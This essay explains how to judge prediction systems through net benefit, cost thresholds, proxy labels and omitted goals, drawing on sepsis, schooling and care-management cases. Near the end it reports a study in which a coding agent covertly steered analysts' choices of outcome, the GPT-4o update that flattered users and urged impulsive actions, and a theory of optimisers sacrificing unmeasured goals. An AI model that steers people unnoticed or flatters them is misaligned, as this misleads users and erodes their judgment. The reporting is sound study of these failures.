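At the study's cut-off, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the rest. A check worth doing at a 5% risk should therefore be done for every patient, and a response justified only when the risk is above 12% should not be based on the alert alone. The model's added value was smaller still, because clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it identified. It identified 183 who had not received them, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

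Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off suited to a rapid response team, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The company also argued that the model would probably have helped those 183 patients. Epic was right that the cut-off should depend on who responds to the alert, but a higher cut-off would have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the cut-off. Different definitions of sepsis and its onset explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

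Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. When each health system set the cut-off to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 2021 results therefore describe an older and weaker version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, when 95 were using its successor.

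Even the better model is suitable for guiding only some clinical responses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. The model had an AUC of 0.89 on the definition of sepsis it was trained to predict. It provided a net benefit only at low action thresholds, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any cut-off. A hospital could use it to decide which patients a nurse should reassess, but not to trigger a treatment that requires sepsis to be more likely than not.

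Results also depend on whether researchers assess each patient once or every prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, using the second version of the model without local training. When they took each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hourly results at the other hospitals were better, perhaps because they had trained the model locally. A hospital can rely on the patient-level figure if a high score puts a patient on a watchlist once, but it needs the hourly figure if every alert interrupts a nurse.

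None of these studies measured whether patients lived longer. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes, and it was a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias.

### Errors that change decisions and errors that do not

An overall score also counts errors the same way whether or not they affect a decision. Suppose the district offers help to pupils whose estimated risk is 5% or more. A pupil whose risk is really 90% still gets an offer if the system estimates it as 60%. A pupil whose risk is really 8% gets no offer if the system estimates it as 1%, although that error is much smaller.

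*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, September 2026) isolated this effect in an experiment on *world models*, which predict what will happen next so that a planning program can choose an action. In a small simulated grid, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers described each situation. Six mattered to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six were distractions, such as a colour that had no effect.

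The researchers then added errors to a perfect model's predictions and controlled where the errors fell. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one whose errors fell only on the distractions reached the goal in 97% of attempts. The other, whose errors fell mainly on the numbers that mattered, reached it in 37%. When the researchers changed the task so that the colour marked which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with errors in the colour dropped from 97% to 82%, although its predictions were no worse than before.

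Rare events caused another failure. One model learned from random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that the agent would be carrying the key after a pickup, so the planner never found a way through the door and failed every attempt.

A grid with twelve numbers is far simpler than a hospital or a school, and the researchers knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the task. When they tried to estimate which ones mattered from data, they failed. Counting only the relevant errors didn't solve the problem either. Among the models that learned from data, the one with the smallest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. The experiment establishes that total error can mislead, but it doesn't provide a replacement score. Wang and colleagues' advice to measure errors separately at the events that decide the outcome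 is easier to apply in other settings.

Total error can also exaggerate differences between models. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four models for steering a simulated drone. The least accurate had 12.6 times the position error of the most accurate, yet each completed 68 or 69 of 100 flights. The extra accuracy would have given a team some speed in certain comparisons, but no detectable improvement in success.

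Averages over people can also hide differences between groups, which *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls "distributional concealment". At Tufts, one cut-off caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but only 35% among patients under 34. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% but also flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis. The district should calculate net benefit separately for each school or age group, since base rates and error rates may differ between them.

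### Who sets the costs

Anyone who chooses a cut-off is also judging, knowingly or not, how much worse a missed case is than a needless response. Epic suggests a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation of the second version of its sepsis model and leaves the final choice to each health system. The scores are not probabilities, so a hospital must first find out what risk a score of 25 represents. At Tufts, 14.5% of the patients who reached that score had sepsis. Responding to all of them makes sense only if a missed case is at least six times as bad as a needless response.

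We cannot use statistics to decide how many needless repeats are worth one pupil correctly held back. The people harmed by the errors, such as the honest claimants in California, have the best claim to help decide, and they are often not the people who run the system. In the district, teachers and parents should help set the ratio before anyone sees the model's results. Vickers and colleagues warn against finding the thresholds at which a model looks good and then recommending those thresholds to patients.

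People who struggle to name a ratio can instead compare outcomes, as *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes. The district could ask parents to choose between two lists. One includes 180 unneeded offers and misses 30 failing pupils; the other includes 60 unneeded offers and misses 60. Parents who prefer the longer list accept 120 more unneeded offers to reach 30 more pupils, so they consider a missed pupil at least four times as bad as an unneeded offer. Their action threshold is therefore 20% or lower.

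People who disagree about how bad each kind of error is can often still agree to adopt a model. Suppose teachers consider a missed pupil 20 times as bad as an unneeded offer of help, and the finance office considers it only five times as bad. Their thresholds are about 5% and 17%, and the district's flags beat both simple policies at either threshold, so both sides can support the model. If parents say 30 times, the threshold falls to about 3%, and offering help to everyone becomes the better policy.

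Experts disagree by similar margins. For predicting bankruptcy, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* cites one estimate that a missed failure is about 35 times as costly as a false alarm, and another of between 10 and 50 times. A team should therefore report its results across the whole disputed range. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, does this for seven cost ratios fixed in advance. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over the plausible range, which is convenient for choosing between models but can hide that one side would lose. If the best policy changes within the range, Vickers and colleagues would call the model's benefit unproven, or limited to people with certain preferences.

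### When human review helps

Teams often respond to a poor result by having a person check each flag. This can turn a negative net benefit positive only if the reviewer can tell right flags from wrong ones. Suppose teachers review the 250 pupils flagged to repeat the year and dismiss half of the flags at random. That leaves 35 pupils who would fail and 90 who would pass, so still only 28% of the flags are right. The net benefit is still negative, at −0.055, and the harm has halved only because the teachers act on half as many flags.

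If the teachers instead dismissed 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, 63 pupils who would fail and 36 who would pass would still be flagged, and net benefit would rise to 0.027. Even if the teachers never dismissed a right flag, they would have to dismiss more than 61% of the wrong ones to do better than holding nobody back. Reviewing flags would also not help the 30 pupils who would fail but whom the model did not flag.

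Reviewers have to keep paying attention too. The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. What staff do after an alert can matter as much as the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a randomised rollout in which a visible warning of septic shock made almost no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). In another study it covers, an alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient, and among patients near the alert's cut-off, the share who needed more intensive care was 10.4 percentage points lower. A randomised trial in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* paired a sepsis flag with an automatic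 message to a pharmacist, and the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. These studies tested different tools on different patients, so they can't show which response works best.

The district can test its reviewers before relying on them. It could give teachers flagged files from an earlier year, with the pupils' names and results removed, and measure what share of the correct flags and what share of the incorrect flags they dismiss. It can then use those two rates in the net benefit formula. Teachers who know the pupils may do better than the test suggests, because they can draw on facts that are not in the files.

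## Choosing what the system predicts

The district uses its record of passes and fails ($Y$) as a proxy for what it cares about, whether pupils have learned enough ($Y^*$). In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues call a systematic difference between the two *outcome measurement error*. The damage it does depends mainly on whether the error is the same for everyone.

### When a perfect prediction ranks people wrongly

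Let $p^*$ now stand for a pupil's chance of not having learned enough by June. Let $\beta$ be the share of such pupils who pass anyway, and $\alpha$ the share of pupils who have learned enough but still fail. The chance of a recorded fail is then:

$$P(Y=\text{fail}) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,p^*$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every pupil and add up to less than 1, a higher true risk always means a higher recorded risk. A model trained on the record can then rank pupils correctly, but the risks it predicts will be wrong. For example, if half of the pupils who have not learned enough pass anyway, and all the pupils who have learned enough pass, a pupil with a true risk of 8% has a recorded risk of 4%. That pupil would miss an offer of help meant for everyone above 5%.

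When the errors differ between groups, recorded risk can rank pupils in the wrong order. Suppose one school passes half of its pupils who have not learned enough, while another passes no such pupils. A pupil at the first school with a true risk of 40% has a recorded risk of 20%. A pupil at the second with a true risk of 30% has a recorded risk of 30%. A model that predicted both recorded risks perfectly would give the tutoring place to the second pupil, whose true risk is lower, and testing the model against recorded outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

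### The care-management algorithm

The best-known case of this is in American health care, where health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many health systems use a risk score to choose whom to enrol. Developers often train the models behind these scores to predict a patient's future medical spending, reasoning that sicker patients cost more. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of patients subject to such models in the millions.

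*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial tool and concluded that Black patients were less likely to be enrolled than white patients with the same level of medical need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) attributes this to unequal access to care. White patients are more likely to seek treatment, so they run up higher bills than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

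Some invented figures show why the usual tests would miss this. Suppose patients with good access to care cost \$3,000 a year for each chronic illness, and patients with poor access cost \$2,000. A patient with good access and four illnesses then costs \$12,000, the same as a patient with poor access and six. A model that predicts cost exactly gives these two patients the same score and is perfectly calibrated on cost in both groups. If the programme takes everyone above \$11,000, it enrols the patient with good access and four illnesses but turns away patients with poor access who have four or five.

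Finding the problem requires comparing the health, rather than the cost, of people in each group who have the same score. That takes a second record, such as a count of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues had both health and spending data, and they showed that predicting a more direct measure of need, instead of spending, made the selection more accurate and fairer. The remedy was to predict a different column in the same records, which takes much less work than building a better algorithm.

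A count of chronic illnesses is still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the records, and people with poor access to care see doctors less often. If their illnesses are undercounted too, the true gap in health at equal scores is wider than the measured one.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical properties. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used that dataset to test common advice about building models.

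### When another input makes decisions worse

The advice is to give the model every available input, since it can ignore useless ones. This works when $Y$ is the outcome people care about, $Y^*$, or differs from it only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it can fail when the error in $Y$ is systematic.

Call the existing inputs $X$ and the proposed extra input $W$. Let $\hat{Y}_X$ be the best forecast of the proxy from $X$ alone, and $\hat{Y}_{X,W}$ the best forecast from both. The steps of their proof can be rearranged to give the change in squared error on the true outcome when a team adds $W$:

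$$E\big[(\hat{Y}_{X,W}-Y^*)^2\big]-E\big[(\hat{Y}_X-Y^*)^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_{X,W}\mid X)\big]-2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,W},Y^*\mid X)\big]$$

The variance term measures how much $W$ spreads out the forecasts for people who looked identical before. The spread helps only if it follows real differences in $Y^*$, which the covariance term measures. If the covariance is zero or negative, the extra input cannot help, and it does harm if it changes any forecasts. This is the condition in their theorem. When forecasts are linear in $W$, including $W$ makes them worse if, among people with the same $X$, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The equation also shows that the new input helps only if the average covariance is more than half the average variance, so a weak positive covariance isn't enough.

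Suppose 200 pupils in the district got the same low grade last year. Half attend a school that marks strictly and half one that marks leniently. Because strict markers give low grades more readily, the pupils at the strict school know more on average. They are still more likely to get a failing grade again this year.

| | Strict school | Lenient school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Have not learned enough by June | 20 | 40 |
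| Recorded as failing | 40 | 20 |
| Forecast from grades alone | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast from grades and school | 40% | 20% |

Adding the school to the model cuts the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.20 when forecasts are compared with recorded fails, but raises it from 0.21 to 0.24 when they are compared with what the pupils have learned. If the district assigns 50 tutoring places among these pupils by lottery, about 15 go to pupils who need help. If it uses the model that includes the school, all 50 go to pupils at the strict school, about 10 of whom need help.

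The example is modelled on one from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues about criminal justice, where risk tools predict arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up that record. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model's inputs will therefore improve its predictions of arrests and may worsen its predictions of offending.

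Researchers compared models with and without location on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about how it varies with location. When they assumed that people arrested in high-policing areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, the model without location did better. When they assumed a strong enough effect in the opposite direction, the model with location did better. We can't tell from the arrest data alone which assumption is right.

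The care-management data also recorded patients' chronic diseases, a closer measure of health need than cost. They trained two models to predict future costs, one using all 150 available predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

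This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a thought experiment, though it comes from one synthetic dataset and an imperfect measure of need. Dropping inputs is also a second-best remedy, suited to cases where a team has only the proxy to predict. A team with a usable record of need should predict need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, rather than predict cost with fewer inputs.

The result complicates the advice to record new features when people with identical inputs have different outcomes. Before adding a feature, a team should ask why it would be related to $Y^*$ and not just to the way someone records $Y$. The team can calculate the feature's link with the proxy from its own data. To estimate the link with $Y^*$, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group, even one too small to train on. In the district, an independently marked test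 for about 200 pupils would be enough.

### How data scientists choose a target

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues asked fifteen data scientists to describe past projects and then choose a prediction target for a hypothetical one. The data scientists weighed validity, meaning whether the target captures the intended concept, against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, how easily it would carry over to other places, and how much money and effort it would require.

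They applied some of these criteria more strictly than others. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance, and one would go ahead with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. They were flexible about validity, particularly if the stakes seemed low or they thought they could compensate elsewhere, for instance in the user interface. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance, unlike validity, comes as a single number. A model can meet the cut-off while predicting the wrong outcome, so a team that sets one should also write down in advance what would make it reject the target.

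When a target fell short, the data scientists used five strategies to repair it.

| Strategy | What one data scientist did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking: reuse an earlier formulation | Tuned an essay-scoring model to the most prominent measure in the literature | The model almost never gave the top mark, and some pupils resubmitted essays dozens of times trying to get it |
| Composing: combine several outcomes | Defined "academic work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades their test scores would predict | The measure agreed closely with later retention and graduation |
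| Swapping: change the outcome | Replaced heart complications of diabetes, which were hard to predict, with kidney complications | The inputs were so close to the new outcome's definition that the model may have found little real signal |
| Bridging: predict a cheap stand-in and check it against a better measure | Estimated reading ability from pupils' work in an early online lesson | The estimates agreed reasonably well with test scores from the few schools that had them |
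| Refining: adjust the definition | Revised the definition of a disease in pets with a vet, 20 to 30 times | The data scientist accepted that about 10% of cases would still be mislabelled |

Bridging is the most useful of these for judging a proxy, because it includes a comparison with something better. Swapping is the riskiest. The data scientist who switched to predicting kidney complications was demonstrating a new method and said the problem would matter more in a clinic, but a performance figure looks the same in both settings.

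One team built a model that accurately predicted the results of coeliac disease tests, and planned to use it on everyone who came to a general clinic. The data scientist then realised that the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. No performance figure could have revealed this flaw. The team considered several workarounds, found none that would work, and ended the project.

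The fifteen participants were recruited through the researchers' own networks, so their accounts can't show how common these habits are, but they do explain how competent people end up with weak targets. Better measurement can also have drawbacks. One participant, who worked on a maths tutoring platform, did not want more tests because they would take time away from lessons.

Software offers little help at this stage because most toolkits come into use after someone has chosen the target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed specifically for constructing a target variable, one by Sivaraman and colleagues and the other by Gala and colleagues.

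### When an AI agent suggests the target

Analysts now often make these choices with an AI agent, and a randomised trial suggests that the agent's preferences can matter more than theirs. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The participants estimated what an advisory programme had achieved for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end the programme. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

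The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

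Across the four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's randomly assigned preference about the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. An agent can therefore shift the result a good deal by influencing what people measure and how, without persuading them of the conclusion.

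The participants' own accounts would not have revealed this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake. Many participants may have had no strong view and accepted a reasonable argument, as they might have from a colleague. The study is small, concerns one fictional task, and comes from the company that makes the agent. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the main effect is far too large to be due to chance, and choosing a target is the kind of decision the study covers, with several defensible answers and no established correct one.

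Before consulting an AI agent, the team should write down which outcome it would have the system predict and why. It can then ask the agent to argue for each candidate outcome in a separate session. If the team changes its mind, the reason will be on file for a reviewer to judge.

### Testing a proxy

No one has $Y^*$ for everybody, so no single test can certify a proxy. A team can still look for signs that the proxy is wrong and estimate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

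In *outcome cross-validation*, the team trains the model on one proxy, then tests its predictions against several other outcomes that experts also consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of child welfare, where an agency may record whether investigators substantiated an allegation, whether someone reported the child again, and whether the child went into foster care or to hospital. The district could train on recorded fails and test against an independently marked exam, teachers' ratings and the following year's grades.

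The team should do this separately for each group as well as overall. For the 200 pupils in the table, the model that includes the school as an input predicts a risk of 40% for the strict school and 20% for the lenient one. On an independent exam that measured learning well, about 20% of pupils at the strict school and 40% at the lenient school would fall short. The same method, comparing another outcome while holding the score fixed, exposes the problem in care management.

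The model should also fail to predict some things. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) compares how well a model predicts several permissible proxies with how well it predicts an impermissible one, which may be a sensitive attribute such as race or an outcome the model was never meant to predict. It points out that a team using a single proxy has no clear standard for how well the model should predict it, and could approve a model that mainly predicts the impermissible one. Suppose the district's scores had an AUC of 0.80 for recorded fails, 0.65 for the independent exam and 0.78 for whether a pupil's family is poor. The 0.80 would look good by itself, but the other two figures suggest that the model tracks poverty more closely than it tracks learning.

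Agreement between outcomes is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the outcomes may share an error. In child welfare, investigators can substantiate only the allegations they hear about, and foster placement usually follows an investigation. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily, both records will be skewed in the same direction, and a model trained on one will predict the other well. Hospital injury records are a better check because they depend less on the agency's decisions, though they also miss a great deal. When outcomes disagree, the team still has to work out which is wrong.

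The Oracle Test needs no data. A team can run it as a short meeting with people who know the work. Someone reads out a sentence such as "This system will tell us exactly how much each patient will cost next year", and everyone writes down what could still go wrong. The team then sorts the answers by type of problem. "Some sick people don't go to the doctor" describes a fault in the proxy, so the team needs a different target. Other answers will concern goals the target leaves out, or past decisions that altered the recorded outcomes, and these need different remedies.

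The test finds only problems that the participants can imagine. A group of engineers and finance staff might well not mention access to care. The test also doesn't show how serious each problem is, so a long list of trivial worries can look worse than one serious fault.

A *sensitivity analysis* shows how much errors in the labels could matter. The team assumes different amounts of error and repeats the calculation behind its decision. In the district, 180 of the 250 flagged pupils passed, as did 720 of the 750 unflagged ones. Suppose every recorded fail is genuine, but some pupils who passed had not learned enough.

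| Share of passes that are wrong: flagged / unflagged | True risk if flagged | True risk if unflagged | Best policy at a 5% threshold | Best policy at a 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 28% | 4% | Use the flags | Use the flags |
| 10% / 10% | 35% | 14% | Help everyone | Use the flags |
| 20% / 5% | 42% | 9% | Help everyone | Use the flags |
| 5% / 20% | 32% | 23% | Help everyone | Help everyone |

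Using the flags to make optional offers, at a threshold of 5%, is justified only if no more than about 1% of the unflagged passes are wrong. For the more demanding form of help, at a threshold of 15%, the limit is about 11%. The district can check whether it meets the 11% limit by giving an independent exam to 100 unflagged pupils who passed. If five of them fell short, the true share of wrong passes would probably lie between 2% and 11%. That is only just good enough, so a cautious district would test more pupils.

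These figures depend on the errors the team thought to include. The table, for instance, leaves out pupils who fail unfairly and any differences between schools. Guerdan and colleagues similarly warn that testing on synthetic data can make a team overconfident if its model of the error is unrealistic. A team should at least include the most damaging pattern of errors, in this case a school that passes many struggling pupils and whose pupils the model seldom flags.

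### Why accurate labels may not be enough

All of these checks are meant to improve the label. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that even a perfect label can leave part of the problem unsolved.

In 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, was working on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. He trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it performed well, with an AUC of 0.86. A second model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. When the researchers asked doctors about this rule, they learned the likely reason. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment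 saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

The death counts were correct, and death was an outcome the doctors cared about directly. The label was wrong only because it described what happened to patients under the care they actually got, while the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias* and distinguishes it from three more familiar faults: data entry errors, incorrect diagnostic test results, and the use of a different kind of quantity altogether, such as cost in place of illness. Better records, tests and proxies can reduce those faults, but no hospital can record what would have happened to its patients under care they did not receive.

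More data from the same hospital would not have helped, because its doctors would have kept treating asthma patients differently. Outcome cross-validation could easily have missed the problem too, because intensive care probably improved these patients' other outcomes, making them look low-risk on several measures. A readable model and a conversation with people who knew how the hospital worked exposed the error. A team can do the same by listing the inputs that raise or lower a model's predictions and asking experienced staff to explain any that surprise them.

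Tal accepts that every label is a proxy in a broad sense, but thinks this error should be distinguished from proxy error because the remedies differ. Obermeyer and colleagues could fix much of the care-management problem by choosing another column of the data as the target. Their new target still recorded illness under the care each patient had received, so a patient whose diabetes was under control thanks to a good doctor would look less needy than one without that help. Whether the programme should treat those two patients alike depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from the data.

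Tal's proposed solution comes from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide, so physicists don't treat any atomic clock as perfectly accurate. They vary conditions such as the density of the caesium atoms, estimate how the clock would have run under ideal conditions, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers to similarly state the ideal conditions under which they define the target, estimate how far real conditions depart from them, and report accuracy against that target with a margin of error. He adds that correcting the pneumonia model would make it both more accurate and fairer, contrary to the common view that one comes at the expense of the other.

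Tal's diagnosis is convincing, but his remedy is less developed. Physicists can change the density of the atoms in a clock, but a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. Methods for estimating such outcomes from existing records depend on assumptions about why doctors chose the treatments they did, and Tal says that ways of reporting the results are in their infancy in machine learning. People may also disagree about the ideal conditions, since a patient, a doctor and an insurer can each define "need" differently.

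Even without a margin of error, a team can adopt the easiest part of his proposal and write out the target in full, including its conditions. "Risk of death" becomes "risk of death within 30 days if this patient is treated at home". The district's "risk of failing" becomes "risk of not having learned enough by June if this pupil gets no tutoring". Anyone who then looks at last year's records can see that the outcome column does not match this target, because some of those pupils did get tutoring.

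## Checking what the objective leaves out

Even if the district could record exactly what each pupil had learned by June, it could still harm pupils by pursuing that one goal. Parents also want their children to sleep, see friends and enjoy school, and an hour of tutoring leaves less time for other things. An *omitted payoff* is a goal that matters to the people who make a decision or live with it but is missing from the system's objective. An omitted payoff differs from a biased label because the recorded quantity can be perfectly accurate.

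Risk tools for bail and sentencing predict outcomes such as rearrest or failure to appear in court. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the evidence on these tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution. Suppose a court must sentence a 60-year-old who stole the savings of hundreds of people and a 22-year-old shoplifter, and their risks of reoffending are 5% and 50%. Sentencing by risk alone would send the shoplifter to prison and the fraudster home. Many judges would do the opposite, even if they accepted both predictions. A judge who overrides a risk score may therefore be pursuing another aim rather than predicting badly, so rearrest figures alone can't show whether the override was a mistake.

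### Why measured goals crowd out unmeasured ones

Economists first studied this problem in human workers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the difficulty of specifying rewards for AI systems to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees who have several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks and pays for results on those, employees will shift time to them from the tasks that earn them nothing extra. For example, teachers paid by test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and a larger bonus will reduce that time further. A fixed salary can then serve the employer better, even though test scores will be lower.

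The argument depends on the tasks competing for the same time and on teachers doing some unmeasured work for its own sake, without extra pay. An optimising program gives no weight to unmeasured work unless someone builds that in.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result for a machine, which they call a robot. They assume the following:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better.
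- The attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one requires less of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The robot keeps going until it has pushed its objective as high as it can.

Suppose the robot settles on a final state in which some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly without reducing its objective, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise its objective, so the state was not final. Any final state must therefore have every omitted attribute at its minimum.

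As a two-attribute example, suppose the district has 10 hours of staff time a week to divide between exam coaching ($a$ hours) and everything else, such as sport, art and pastoral care ($b$ hours). Both have diminishing returns, and the total value to pupils is $U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The system's objective contains only exam results, $\sqrt{a}$.

| Exam coaching | Everything else | System's objective | Total value |
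|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first, extra coaching adds about 0.35 per hour and takes away 0.18 through lost activities, so pupils benefit overall. The two rates are equal at five hours, and after that each further hour does more harm than good. The objective keeps rising throughout the table, so it doesn't show when this happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in overall benefit in a model of a content feed with four attributes, whichever two the designers include in the objective.

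Their main theorem states that continued optimisation can leave the person worse off without limit, under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns tend to produce the second condition. The district doesn't meet the first, because hours cannot drop below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Trust between parents and a school might be able to fall much further.

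The result holds only if trade-offs eventually become bad ones. If every hour were worth the same wherever the district spent it, so that $U = a + b$, moving all 10 hours to coaching would leave the total at 10. The model also assumes that the robot can always trade one attribute for another, but pupils who learn to read better may also gain confidence. The theorem describes what happens in the end, so it can't be used to estimate how soon the harm begins.

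Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove that three remedies work if returns are also smooth and diminishing. They call an attribute *sensitive* if a little more of it adds a lot of value for the resources it uses.

| Remedy | What they prove | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every omitted attribute at its present level | Any gain in the objective is an equal gain in true value | A way to protect things that nobody listed |
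| Let people revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals | Each step is an improvement, if the objective always contains the most sensitive attributes | A robot that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly |
| Do both, each time working on only the most and least sensitive attributes | The process reaches the best attainable state | All of the above |

The first remedy would stop the district from improving anything, because all 10 hours are in use and any added coaching has to replace something else. The second would let the district add coaching up to five hours and then stop. Without the condition about waste, the second remedy guarantees nothing. A robot might then destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both remedies would be hard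 to implement, and their proofs assume someone knows which attributes are most sensitive. The proofs are most useful as an argument for taking small steps and reviewing the results after each one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

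OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which score a response on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Training therefore gave some weight to preventing sycophancy, but too little, whereas the robot in the theorem would give it none. In an earlier statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records whether a reply pleased someone at the time, not whether the advice turned out well a month later.

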